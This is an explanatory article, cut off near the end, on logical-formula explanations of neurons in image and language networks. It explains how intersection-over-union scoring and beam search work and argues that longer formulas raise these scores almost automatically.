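# How longer logical formulas inflate the interpretability scores of neurons

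## What is a logical-formula explanation of a neuron, and how is it scored?

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which produces a number called its activation. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside these networks, try to describe in ordinary words what makes a neuron's activation rise. One method is to take data in which people have labelled things such as water, beds or the colour blue, record where the neuron is strongly active, and look for the label that appears in the same places. A logical-formula explanation, often called a "compositional explanation", joins several labels with AND, OR and NOT, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Researchers usually score a formula by how much the places where it is true overlap with the places where the neuron is strongly active.

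In image networks, "neuron" here means one channel of a convolutional layer. For each image, the channel outputs a small grid of activations, called the activation map, whose cells correspond to regions of the image. A concept is a human label that is present or absent at each location in the data, where a location is one pixel in the work on vision and one pair of sentences in the work on language. The labelled data form the probing dataset, which can differ from the network's training data.

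### One concept per neuron

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) set out the procedure that the later work extends. They treated each neuron as if it were a segmentation model, a program that marks the pixels belonging to a given thing, and measured how well it marked the pixels of each concept on a long list. The concepts came from Broden, a dataset they built by merging five collections of labelled images, with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene labels apply to whole images, so every pixel in a photograph of a bullring is labelled "bullring".

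For each neuron the procedure runs as follows.

1. Pass every image in the probing dataset through the network and collect the neuron's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the neuron's activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the resolution of the labels by bilinear interpolation, which fills the new pixels with weighted averages of the neighbouring cells.
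4. Mark as "on" every pixel whose interpolated activation reaches the threshold. The set of these pixels is the neuron's activation mask.
5. Compare the mask with the pixels of each concept, and give the neuron the concept with the highest score.

The score is intersection over union, or IoU. If N is the set of locations in the activation mask and C the set of locations that carry the concept, then

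IoU = |N ∩ C| / |N ∪ C|

This is the number of locations where the neuron and the concept are both on, divided by the number where at least one of them is. It is 1 when the two sets of locations are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. Bau and colleagues added up the counts over the dataset before dividing, so an image with a large lake counts more than one with a puddle. They counted only images with at least one label from the concept's category, because some of the merged collections lack some types of label.

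Even good scores on this scale are low because the mask holds only about 0.5% of all pixels by construction. A concept that covers 5% of the pixels cannot score above 0.1, even if every active pixel lies inside it. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector of a concept if its IoU exceeded 0.04. They reported that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors in each network but left the ranking of the networks stable.

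Paid raters also judged the labels. They saw 15 images with the neuron's most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the raters accepted 71% of the procedure's labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. Both figures cover only the 194 of 256 neurons that people had found interpretable, so they don't measure how well the labels fit the other 62.

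### From a concept to a formula

A single label can be too crude. A neuron may respond to dogs without being specialised for dogs, and some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes a neuron that Network Dissection labels "bullring". The paper's longer explanations of this neuron list tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, and exclude football fields.

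They addressed this by enlarging the set of candidate explanations. Every concept is a formula, and applying a logical operator to one or more formulas makes a new formula. At each location, "A AND B" is on if both parts are on, "A OR B" is on if at least one part is on, and "NOT A" is on if A is off. The length of a formula is the number of concepts in it, counting repeats, so "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" has length three. IoU is calculated as before, with C now the set of locations where the whole formula is on.

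A plain search cannot feasibly score every candidate formula for every neuron because there are too many. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) gives a rule for counting formulas built by adding one concept at a time without repeating any. With 1,105 concepts and three connectives (AND, OR, AND NOT), the rule yields about 12 billion formulas of up to three concepts.

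Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which extends only the most promising formulas. As Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) describe it in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, the search first scores each concept on its own and keeps the few with the highest IoU as the beam. It then joins each formula in the beam to each concept, pools the new formulas with the old ones, scores the pool, and again keeps only the best. The search repeats this step up to a maximum formula length that the researcher has fixed in advance, and the formula with the highest IoU becomes the explanation.

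Mu and Andreas kept ten formulas in the beam. With 1,105 concepts and three connectives, each round scores about 33,000 new formulas, a tiny fraction of the full space. Because the old formulas stay in the pool, a short one can remain until the end if no addition improves it. For example, one neuron they list has a six-concept explanation under a limit of ten. "Length 10" in their results therefore means at most ten concepts.

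Beam search can miss the best formula because it never returns to a candidate that it dropped early. La Rosa and Gilpin built a search that is guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU and compared it with a beam search of width five. The two searches returned different formulas for 9% of neurons in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. In one case, the beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, while the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with an IoU of 0.040. For the ResNet neurons on which the searches disagreed, the beam search scored only slightly lower, with an average IoU of 0.073 compared with 0.077 for the exact search.

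### The two tasks of Mu and Andreas

Their vision experiment explained the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs sorted by type of scene. The probing dataset was ADE20K, a set of scene photographs with pixel-level labels, from which they drew 1,105 concepts: scenes, objects, parts and colours. They kept Network Dissection's threshold, so each neuron's mask held the top 0.5% of its activations.

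The language experiment used natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Mu and Andreas explained neurons in a recurrent network trained on the 570,000 sentence pairs of the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. The neurons were in a layer of 1,024 close to the output, where the network has already merged the two sentences into one representation, so each neuron has a single activation for each pair. The probing dataset was the 10,000 pairs of the corpus's validation set.

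The concepts for these pairs came from the text itself, not from hand labelling. Each of the 2,000 most common words gives two concepts, one for its presence in the premise and one for its presence in the hypothesis. Part-of-speech tags, assigned by a standard tagger, give concepts in the same way. Four more concepts record whether the two sentences share more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of their words. Besides AND, OR and NOT, Mu and Andreas allowed an operator called NEIGHBORS, which replaces a word with an OR over the five words closest to it in a standard map of word meanings. In plain words, one of the resulting explanations is "'nobody' is in the hypothesis, AND NOT 'hair', an adverb or a possessive 's in the premise", with an IoU of 0.465.

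The language and vision scores are on different scales, and a figure this high would be extraordinary in the vision task. The language neurons set negative sums to zero, and Mu and Andreas counted a neuron as on whenever its activation was above zero. They also left out neurons that were on for fewer than 500 of the 10,000 pairs, so a language mask covers at least 5% of the pairs, ten times the share that a vision mask covers.

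The choice of mask also affects scores within a single network. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) split each neuron's activations into five bands, from weakest to strongest, and searched for a formula of up to three concepts in each. With human labels on ADE20K, the average IoU in a ResNet-18 fell from 0.219 in the weakest band to 0.070 in the strongest. An IoU is therefore meaningful only for a given threshold and probing dataset, and comparisons between formulas have to hold both fixed.

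### A worked example

Mu and Andreas illustrate their method with the explanation "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" for one neuron of the ResNet-18. At a maximum length of three, it is the best formula found for two of the 512 neurons. The counts below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose that the neuron fires at 100 locations. Call a location of a formula a hit if the neuron fires there and an extra if it does not. The union in the IoU consists of the neuron's active locations plus the extras, so

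IoU = hits / (active locations + extras)

"Water" covers 200 locations (40 hits and 160 extras). "OR river" adds 60 locations (15 hits and 45 extras). "AND NOT blue" then removes 100 locations (5 hits and 95 extras).

| Formula (invented counts) | Hits | Extras | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 40 | 160 | 40 / 260 = 0.154 |
| water OR river | 55 | 205 | 55 / 305 = 0.180 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 50 | 110 | 50 / 210 = 0.238 |

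Adding a term with OR can only enlarge a formula's set of locations, while adding one with AND NOT can only shrink it. Here, OR picks up some activity that "water" had missed but also adds more wrong locations. AND NOT removes five correct locations, but the score still rises because it also removes 95 wrong ones.

The final formula still fits the neuron loosely. Half of the neuron's activity lies outside the formula, and the neuron is inactive at 110 of the formula's 160 locations. Yet its score of 0.238 would be high in the vision task, and is more than 50% higher than the 0.154 for "water" alone.

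### One number chooses the formula and grades it

In the example, the search uses IoU to choose which formula to keep at each step. The same IoU, computed on the same data, is then used to measure how good the final explanation is. Mu and Andreas call IoU an explicit measure of quality and take its rise with formula length to mean that the explanations improve. One NeurIPS reviewer of their paper, *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), accepted this interpretation, listing the plot of IoU against maximum formula length among the paper's strengths as a good way to measure how effective the explanations are.

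A year later, Makinwa and colleagues objected that when the same metric is used to generate and evaluate explanations, formulas beat single concepts by design, and longer explanations always look better than more precise ones. A single concept is itself a formula, so a search that also allows longer formulas can still choose anything Network Dissection could have chosen, and it picks a longer formula only if that scores higher. A formula chosen for having the highest IoU among tens of thousands will have a good IoU, whether or not it tells a person anything new about the neuron.

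Evidence independent of the score would help, as human ratings did for Network Dissection. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of methods for explaining language models, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) found it regrettable that Mu and Andreas had not validated their approach, either for usefulness to people or for faithfulness to the model. This criticism is a little severe, since Mu and Andreas did inspect 128 vision neurons by hand and used some formulas to design inputs that changed the network's predictions. But neither exercise tested whether a formula with a higher IoU explains its neuron better than a shorter one with a lower IoU.

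La Rosa and Gilpin continue this practice in their 2025 paper. They use labels from a segmentation model instead of human annotators, search for the formula with the highest IoU, and report that IoU as a measure of quality, alongside two other metrics and a user study. They presented an exact search in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It defines the best explanation as the formula with the highest IoU within the length limit, so the highest possible score depends on the limit the researcher sets.

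## How much does the score rise as formulas get longer?

In Mu and Andreas's vision experiment, increasing the maximum formula length from one concept to ten raised the mean IoU of the 512 neurons by 68%, from 0.059 to 0.099. They report a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹, which makes chance variation between neurons an implausible cause. The mean IoU leveled off beyond ten concepts, so they used that limit for the rest of their vision analysis.

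About two-thirds of the increase from one concept to ten comes from the second and third concepts. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of search on the last convolutional block of a ResNet-18 that Mu and Andreas had made available, again with labels from ADE20K. The mean IoU was 0.058 with one concept, 0.076 with two and 0.085 with three, so the second concept added about 0.018 and the third about 0.009. Judging by the 0.099 for ten concepts, the next seven add about 0.002 each.

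Beam search understates the rise, because it always finds the best formula at length one but can miss it at greater lengths. The shortfall is probably small. On the ResNet neurons where beam search and the exact search of La Rosa and Gilpin disagreed, the exact search raised the average score by only 0.004.

Mu and Andreas note that the flattening agrees with earlier work by Fong and Vedaldi, who found that few neurons detect more than ten distinct concepts. But the flattening is only weak evidence for this, because the search tends to add the most useful concepts first. Later concepts therefore tend to raise the score less, no matter how many concepts the neuron detects.

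In the language-inference model, scores were still rising past 30 concepts, with no such plateau. Some of that rise may come from formulas fitting chance patterns in the 10,000 sentence pairs, which scoring them on held-out pairs can help detect. Mu and Andreas considered short formulas useful enough already and printed examples of at most five concepts, although scores were still rising at that length.

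### Individual neurons

Network Dissection labels neuron 106 "bullring". The neuron's ten-concept formula joins eight sports grounds with OR (bullring, pitch, volleyball court, batter's box, baseball stadium, baseball field, tennis court and badminton court) and excludes football fields and railings. Mu and Andreas give its IoU as 0.05 with one concept, 0.12 with three and 0.17 with ten. Makinwa and colleagues give the same scores to three decimals (0.049, 0.121 and 0.169). They also list 0.157 between the last two, and that score must belong to a formula of four to nine concepts.

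The score of neuron 106 more than triples, well above the average rise of 68%. An appendix to Mu and Andreas's paper gives a better picture of the range because it lists neurons 0 to 39 in order instead of picking good cases. The table shows some of them alongside neuron 106.

| Neuron | Best single concept | IoU, one concept | IoU, up to three | IoU, up to ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | reception | 0.075 | 0.106 | 0.107 |
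| 3 | auditorium | 0.094 | 0.177 | 0.230 |
| 16 | indoor ice rink | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.112 |
| 24 | fireplace | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
| 28 | alley | 0.045 | 0.081 | 0.092 |
| 32 | red | 0.045 | 0.058 | 0.069 |
| 106 | bullring | 0.049 | 0.121 | 0.169 |

For neuron 0, the three-concept formula is "reception OR work surface OR bar". The ten-concept version adds ticket counters and button panels and excludes desks, tables, home offices, bottles and drawers. These seven extra concepts raise the IoU by 0.001. The search keeps them because it doesn't require a minimum gain.

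At the other extreme, neuron 16's score rises more than threefold. Its first three concepts are an ice rink, a basketball court and a martial arts gym, and the longer formula adds windmills, hangars, fire escapes and subway corridors, among others. Mu and Andreas classed this neuron as polysemantic, and a single label would clearly leave out much of what activates it. Here the added concepts do seem to describe something about the neuron, although the formula is hard to summarise.

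After looking at neuron 32's images, Mu and Andreas described it as responding to red things, which matches its best single concept, "red". The best three-concept formula scores higher, but it lists fire stations, bullrings and boxing rings instead of "red". Anyone who read only that formula would have to guess what the three places have in common.

Formula length also overstates how much some formulas contain. Under a limit of ten, the search returned this seven-concept formula for neuron 28:

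(((((medina OR kasbah) OR alley) AND building) OR kasbah) OR medina) AND NOT railing

"Medina" and "kasbah" each appear twice because the search can only add concepts at the end. "AND building" removed the parts of medinas and kasbahs that aren't labeled "building", so the search had to add both concepts again to get those parts back. A formula with five concepts picks out exactly the same locations: "((alley AND building) OR medina OR kasbah) AND NOT railing".

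As formulas get longer, neurons also stop sharing them. Mu and Andreas found that at length one, 42% of the labels in use belonged to only one neuron, while "pool table" was the label for 15. At a maximum length of three, 97% of the formulas were unique, and at ten all of them were. This uniqueness only weakly supports their inference that the neurons are specialised, because a search over about 12 billion formulas of up to three concepts would give different formulas to most pairs of neurons whose masks differ even slightly.

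### The comparison across four networks

Makinwa and colleagues checked how often a neuron's formula of length three scores higher than its best single concept, using the final layers of four networks trained on Places365. They used the same ADE20K concepts as Mu and Andreas, except for 12 that had fewer than five examples.

| Network | Neurons | Share for which the length-three formula had the higher IoU |
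|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 99.8% |
| AlexNet | 256 | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 99.95% |
| DenseNet-161 | 2,208 | 99.95% |

By these percentages, three of the 5,024 neurons are exceptions. Makinwa and colleagues also plotted the mean IoU of the ResNet-18 neurons for formulas of length one to ten and found the same general rise as Mu and Andreas did.

They attribute this near-unanimity to using one score both to choose formulas and to grade them. The count would be much the same whether the formulas explained the neurons well or badly. It also treats a gain of 0.001 and a gain of 0.1 as equal wins. Makinwa and colleagues point out that rewarding length conflicts with the literature on explanation, according to which good explanations are selective and precise. Their alternative score, Detection Accuracy, splits the same neurons far more evenly between single concepts and formulas.

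La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, state that longer formulas can raise IoU "artificially". They cite the two earlier papers for this but don't measure it themselves. Two of them also co-wrote the paper with Makinwa, so the statement isn't independent confirmation. The three researchers still search for the formula with the highest IoU, but recommend reading that score alongside several others.

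### Is the rise peculiar to IoU?

Bykov and colleagues developed a method called INVERT that searches for formulas by a different score, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It works on whole images, so it needs neither pixel labels nor an activation threshold. INVERT usually averages a neuron's activation map into one number per image. It then considers every pair made up of one image for which the formula is true and one for which it is false:

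AUC = pairs in which the neuron is more active on the image where the formula is true / all pairs

An AUC of 1 means that the neuron ranks every image that fits the formula above every image that does not, and an AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

To measure the effect of length, Bykov and colleagues took 50 random neurons from each of four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They probed the neurons with ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images per class, and added 473 broader categories such as "truck". They varied formula length from one to five, and the minimum share of images a formula had to cover from zero to 1%.

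With no minimum formula length, the highest AUC typically belonged to a single class rather than a longer formula. This is because ImageNet's classes are equal in size and do not overlap, so the AUC of "A OR B" is roughly the average of the two classes' AUCs. Joining the best class to a worse one therefore lowers the score. AND does not help either, because no image belongs to two classes.

When Bykov and colleagues required formulas to cover more images, AUC did rise with length. Each class makes up 0.1% of the images, so a minimum of 0.5% excludes single classes, and a formula of length one can only name a broader category. Longer formulas can combine concepts into a group that matches the neuron better. But broader formulas can also score lower than narrow ones of the same length. For one ResNet-18 neuron, a three-concept formula naming recreational vehicles, trailer trucks and garbage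 trucks covered 0.3% of the images and had an AUC of 0.960. A broader three-concept formula, built from public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, covered 1.6% and had an AUC of 0.823.

INVERT also tests each explanation for statistical significance, to guard against labels that fit by luck. But the test covers only one formula, which the search has picked from many. With 1,473 concepts and the three best formulas kept at each step, each extension produces 17,676 candidates. Even if a neuron were unrelated to all of them, we would expect about 880 to pass at the 0.05 level that Bykov and colleagues use.

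In a second experiment, in the appendix to their paper, Bykov and colleagues got very different results for AUC. They ran both searches on networks trained on Places365, with ADE20K as the probing dataset and formula lengths of one, two and three. They then computed both scores for the formulas each search returned. Each cell in the table lists the averages at the three lengths, in order.

| Layer | IoU search: IoU | IoU search: AUC | AUC search: AUC | AUC search: IoU |
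|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, block 4 | 0.058, 0.076, 0.085 | 0.837, 0.831, 0.818 | 0.896, 0.997, 0.998 | 0.006, 0.002, 0.003 |
| ResNet-18, block 3 | 0.012, 0.019, 0.024 | 0.555, 0.573, 0.571 | 0.883, 0.996, 0.997 | 0.001, 0.002, 0.002 |
| DenseNet-161, final features | 0.036, 0.046, 0.050 | 0.745, 0.725, 0.713 | 0.893, 0.996, 0.997 | 0.002, 0.004, 0.004 |
| DenseNet-161, dense block 4 | 0.015, 0.022, 0.036 | 0.688, 0.693, 0.685 | 0.901, 0.996, 0.997 | 0.001, 0.003, 0.003 |

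In every layer, the score that guided the search rose with each added concept. Adding just a second concept raised AUC from about 0.9 to nearly 1, so the effect isn't limited to IoU. The labels probably explain why the AUC results were so different on ImageNet. An ADE20K image has many labels, so combining two of them can single out a handful of images. A formula that is true only of the image on which the neuron is most active would have an AUC of 1, even if it left out everything else that activates the neuron. Consistent with this, the formulas chosen by AUC have very low IoUs, which means they capture little of the neuron's strong activity.

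The relative rise in IoU was larger in the two layers where single concepts fitted worst. Going from one concept to three raised average IoU by 94% in block 3 of the ResNet-18 and 141% in dense block 4 of the DenseNet-161, compared with 46% and 37% in the other two layers. Even then, the averages in the two worst-fitted layers were only 0.024 and 0.036, below the 0.04 cut-off that Network Dissection uses for calling a neuron a detector.

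Although IoU rose with formula length, the average AUC of the formulas chosen by IoU was lower at length three than at length one in three of the four layers, and slightly higher in the fourth. None of these changes in AUC exceeded 0.032, which is small compared with the standard deviation across neurons (0.10 to 0.17), so they don't establish that longer formulas are worse by AUC.

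## Why does a longer formula almost never score lower?

A search that allows longer formulas can still return any shorter one, so raising the maximum length can never lower the best available score.

In symbols, let F(n) be the set of all formulas with at most n concepts. Every formula in F(3) is also in F(10), so

highest IoU in F(10) ≥ highest IoU in F(3)

This argument holds for any score that the search maximises, not just IoU, and it doesn't depend on the formulas describing neurons. This is one reason why AUC also rose with length when Bykov and colleagues searched for the highest AUC on ADE20K. But the guarantee covers only the score being maximised, on the data used for the search. A different score can fall, as AUC did in three of the four layers when they searched by IoU instead.

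### Beam search and formulas of an exact length

The inequality assumes that the search finds the best formula. Beam search may not, but its top score cannot fall from one round to the next if shorter formulas stay in the beam, as they do in La Rosa and Gilpin's pseudocode. Only a higher-scoring formula can replace the top one. With the same beam width, searches with limits of three and ten share their first three rounds, so the longer search has already found whatever the shorter one would return.

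La Rosa and colleagues describe beam search slightly differently, with each round extending only the best formulas of the latest length. Even if such a search had to return a formula of exactly ten concepts, and so couldn't return a shorter one, the score would hardly ever fall, because a formula can get longer without changing which locations it picks out. For example, La Rosa and Gilpin found that the scene labels "ball pit" and "dining room" never occur together in their data. "Ball pit AND NOT dining room" therefore picks out the same locations as "ball pit" and has the same IoU, although a reader might think it means something more specific.

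Empty clauses like this are easy to find because, as La Rosa and Gilpin point out, most concepts in these datasets don't overlap. Their search gives such clauses a score of zero to avoid checking duplicates. This cannot lower the final score, since the search can still return the shorter formula.

Nesting explains why no neuron should score lower with a length-three formula in the comparison by Makinwa and colleagues. It also suggests that the three of their 5,024 neurons that didn't score higher were ties. It doesn't explain why the other 5,021 did score higher, which depends on how easily one more concept can raise the IoU.

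### When does one more concept raise the IoU?

Suppose that a neuron is active at *a* locations, and that the current formula has *h* hits and *e* extras. Then

IoU = h / (a + e)

Now join another concept to the formula with OR. Suppose that it brings in *x* new hits and *y* new extras, counting only locations that the formula did not already cover. The new score is (h + x) / (a + e + y). Multiplying out the fractions shows that this is higher than the old score exactly when

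x / y > h / (a + e)

The right-hand side is the current IoU, so OR raises the score when the ratio of new hits to new extras exceeds it. If there are no new extras, any new hit raises the score.

AND NOT works in the other direction. If it removes *x* hits and *y* extras, the new score is (h − x) / (a + e − y), which is higher than the old one exactly when

x / y < h / (a + e)

So AND NOT raises the score when the ratio of removed hits to removed extras is below the current IoU. The same condition applies to AND, which removes every location outside the added concept.

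The invented counts for "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" fit both rules. "OR river" added 15 hits and 45 extras, a ratio of 0.333, which is above the previous IoU of 0.154. "AND NOT blue" removed 5 hits and 95 extras, a ratio of 0.053, which is below the previous IoU of 0.180.

Adding a concept with OR raises the score if the neuron is active at more than IoU / (1 + IoU) of the added locations, where IoU is the score before the change. AND NOT raises it if the neuron is active at less than that share of the removed locations.

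| Current IoU | Break-even firing rate |
|---|---|
| 0.059 (mean for single concepts in vision) | 5.6% |
| 0.099 (mean for up to ten concepts in vision) | 9.0% |
| 0.238 (invented water example) | 19.2% |
| 0.465 ("nobody" neuron in language inference) | 31.7% |
| 1 | 50% |

At an IoU of 0.059, adding a concept can raise the score even if the neuron is silent at 94% of the added locations. A vision neuron fires at 0.5% of all locations, so it must fire about eleven times as often at the added locations as it does overall. But the search covers more than a thousand concepts, and a few of them will usually reach that rate.

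The break-even rate is always lower than the firing rate within the current formula, so adding a concept can raise the IoU while making the formula less reliable. Suppose a neuron has 100 active locations and the formula covers 80 locations, with 10 hits and 70 extras. The IoU is 10/170, or 0.059, and the neuron fires at 12.5% of the formula's locations. An OR then adds 500 locations, with 30 hits and 470 extras. The IoU rises to 40/640, or 0.0625, but the neuron fires at only 6.9% of the longer formula's locations. The formula now covers 40% of the neuron's activity instead of 10%. Whether it is a better explanation depends on whether a reader cares more about coverage or reliability, but IoU weighs the two by a fixed rule.

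AND NOT changes what a formula matches only where labels overlap. La Rosa and Gilpin separate locations with exactly one label from those with several, and note that AND NOT can remove only locations with several. In data where each pixel has at most one label, AND NOT removes nothing and AND matches no pixels, so any gain from length has to come from OR. The labels in Broden overlap a great deal. Colour labels overlap almost every object, so the search has many small pieces it can remove. La Rosa and Gilpin's examples of beam-search results include "(person AND NOT black) AND NOT brown" for an AlexNet neuron, with an IoU of 0.029, and "(drawer AND NOT grey) AND NOT white" for a DenseNet neuron, with an IoU of 0.043.

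Each round of Mu and Andreas's search tries about 33,000 longer formulas, and the best score stays the same only if none of them beats it. Even when adding one concept can't improve the best formula, adding two may, because the beam also keeps formulas that score below the best. It is therefore unsurprising that the score strictly rises for nearly every neuron, whatever the neuron responds to.

The rules also help explain why the gains shrink. An OR that adds *x* hits and *y* extras changes the score by

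(x − IoU × y) / (a + e + y)

A concept that covers few of the neuron's active locations can therefore add only a little to the score, even if the neuron fires everywhere the concept occurs. As the score rises, the break-even rate for OR also rises, and fewer active locations remain to be covered. AND NOT becomes easier to use, because the neuron can fire at a larger share of the removed locations without lowering the score, but it can't add active locations that the formula has missed.

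### How high can the score go?

La Rosa and Gilpin write that the maximum IoU "would converge to 1" if formulas could be of any length. They are referring to an optimistic estimate that their search uses to decide which formulas to extend. This estimate approaches 1 if every active location has a label, because it assumes the most favourable overlap between concepts. The best score a real formula can reach may be much lower.

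A formula's value at a location depends only on the labels there, which limits how closely it can match the neuron. If two white patches of wall in bedroom photographs have the same labels but the neuron is active at only one, every formula includes both patches or neither, however many concepts it contains. This must be common in the vision task. The neuron's mask comes from a small grid of activations enlarged to the size of the image, so its edges run across walls and floors instead of following the outlines that annotators drew.

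Locations therefore fall into groups with identical labels, and a formula must include or exclude each group as a whole. Here is an invented dataset of 20,000 locations in four groups. The neuron is active at 100 of the locations, the usual 0.5%.

| Group with identical labels | Hits | Extras | Hits / extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| white bathtub | 50 | 50 | 1.000 |
| white wall | 30 | 170 | 0.176 |
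| grey floor | 15 | 285 | 0.053 |
| blue sky | 5 | 19,395 | 0.0003 |

A formula that covers only the bathtubs has an IoU of 50/150, or 0.333. By the rule for OR, adding another group would raise the IoU only if its ratio of hits to extras were above 0.333, and no group meets that condition. Adding the walls lowers the IoU to 80/320, or 0.250. Adding the floors as well lowers it to 95/605, or 0.157, and including everything lowers it to 100/20,000, or 0.005. Without the bathtubs, the best choice is the walls alone, at 30/270, or 0.111. So no formula of any length can beat 0.333, which the single concept "bathtub" already reaches.

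More detailed labels would raise this ceiling without any change in the neuron. Suppose annotators split the bathtubs into rims, with 45 hits and 5 extras, and basins, with 5 hits and 45 extras. The formula "rim" would then score 45/105, or 0.429. A low ceiling may therefore reflect the labels as much as the neuron. Mu and Andreas similarly list concepts missing from Broden among the possible reasons why their formulas leave some behaviour unexplained.

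The search can lower the ceiling further because it builds formulas by adding one concept at a time to the end. In general, it cannot build "(bed AND red) OR (sofa AND blue)" this way. If the last step were "OR blue", the formula would be true of everything blue, including blue beds. If it were "AND blue", the formula would be false of red beds. Ending with another of the concepts, or using AND NOT, fails for similar reasons. Mu and Andreas's definition of formulas includes this one, but their search extends formulas only with single concepts.

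Active locations with no label also limit the score, because a formula built with OR, AND and AND NOT is never true where all of its concepts are absent. A formula that begins with NOT can cover unlabelled locations, but it would also cover every other location where the negated concept is absent.

The ceiling is probably much higher in the language task. Each sentence pair contains many words, and each common word is a separate concept, so few of the 10,000 pairs are likely to have exactly the same labels. If every pair had a unique combination of labels, an unrestricted formula could pick out exactly the pairs that activate the neuron and reach an IoU of 1. A higher ceiling fits the continued rise in language scores past 30 concepts, although chance matches may account for part of that rise. Vision scores level off after ten concepts, which fits a lower ceiling, but the formulas may not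 have reached it, because the remaining gains could be too small to see in the average.

### How much does a more thorough search add?

A longer limit gives the search more formulas to choose from, but the search also has to find the good ones. With C concepts and three connectives, the rule that La Rosa and Gilpin use to count the candidates gives the number of formulas with exactly k concepts as

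3^(k−1) × C × (C − 1) × … × (C − k + 1)

With 1,105 concepts, only about 3.7 million of the 12 billion formulas of up to three concepts have fewer than three. Allowing a fourth concept would multiply the total by about 3,300. These totals include both "water OR river" and "river OR water", even though they mean the same thing.

La Rosa and Gilpin overstate how long a plain exhaustive search would take. They estimate about 400 million hours, assuming 0.005 seconds per formula. The 1,198 concepts of Broden give about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts, so at that speed the search would take about 21,000 hours, or two and a half years, for one neuron. They appear to have multiplied 0.005 seconds by 2.8 × 10¹⁴, their estimate of the number of elementary operations, instead of by the number of formulas. Even the corrected time would be far too long for a layer of 512 neurons.

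Their exact search avoids most of this work by ruling out whole families of formulas at once. In outline, it works as follows.

1. Count the hits and extras of every concept, separating locations with one label from locations with several.
2. For each concept, use these counts to calculate an upper and a lower limit on the best IoU that any formula starting with it could reach within the maximum length.
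3. Discard every starting point whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit found so far.
4. Take the remaining candidate with the highest upper limit and recalculate its limits image by image, which is slower but more precise.
5. If it still looks promising, extend it with every concept and connective, and calculate limits for the results. If it needs no further extension, calculate its exact IoU.
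6. Repeat until no candidate is left that could beat the best formula found.

The limits depend on how each connective combines labels. In an example from La Rosa and Gilpin's conference slides, "dog" and "white" each have two hits at locations with several labels. These could be the same two locations or four different ones, so "dog OR white" has between two and four such hits. For the upper limit on IoU, the search uses the most possible hits and the fewest possible extras. This limit is never lower than the true score, so the search cannot discard the best formula by mistake.

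In a test on 50 ResNet neurons, with Broden's 1,198 concepts and a maximum length of three, the search took about 96 minutes per neuron, compared with about 99 minutes for a plain beam search of width five. It calculated the exact IoU of only 47 formulas per neuron on average, while the plain beam search did so for nearly 54,000. A beam search that uses similar estimates to skip weak candidates took only about two minutes.

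The table compares formulas from exact search with those from beam search. The slides add a fourth network, EfficientViT, but omit its average scores.

| Network | Neurons with a different formula | Share of these with equal IoU | Mean IoU where formulas differ: beam search, exact search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 9% | 17% | 0.073, 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 2% | 0.046, 0.049 |
| DenseNet | 39% | 27% | 0.039, 0.041 |
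| EfficientViT | 26% | 8% | – |

Some individual gains are larger than these averages. For ResNet neuron 30, beam search joined three scenes with OR (balcony interior, indoor control tower and home dinette) and reached an IoU of 0.088. The exact search found "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior", which has the same length and an IoU of 0.100, 14% higher. Beam search would have found this formula if "table AND dining room" had been among the five formulas it kept after the second round. But for neuron 45, the exact search raised the IoU only from 0.1632 to 0.1633.

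A wider beam would catch some of these cases, but it doesn't guarantee a higher score. The extra formulas can produce new candidates that displace the one that would have led to the best answer. Only the exact search guarantees that no formula within the limit scores higher.

The choice of search method affects scores far less than formula length does. Using exact search instead of beam search adds less than 0.001 to the mean IoU in each of the three networks with reported scores, averaged over all neurons, including those for which the two searches agreed. Bykov and colleagues found that going from one concept to three added 0.027 in the last block of a ResNet-18 and 0.014 in the final features of a DenseNet-161. They used a different concept list, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. At a maximum length of three, researchers can therefore compare average scores from the two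 searches with little distortion, provided that they use the same length limit, concepts and data.

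## Does a higher score mean the neuron is better understood?

IoU rises with formula length for almost any neuron, so the rise does not by itself show that longer formulas explain neurons better. Showing that requires evidence that the search did not optimise for. Mu and Andreas offer some by manually inspecting neurons, comparing IoU with the network's accuracy, and using formulas to design inputs that would fool the network.

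### Inspecting neurons by hand

They drew 128 of the 512 vision neurons at random and examined them along with their formulas of up to ten concepts. In their judgement, 88 neurons (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 40 (31%) were polysemantic. They sorted the 88 into three groups:

- 50 respond to things that look alike and have related names, such as kinds of tower or parts of a bathroom.
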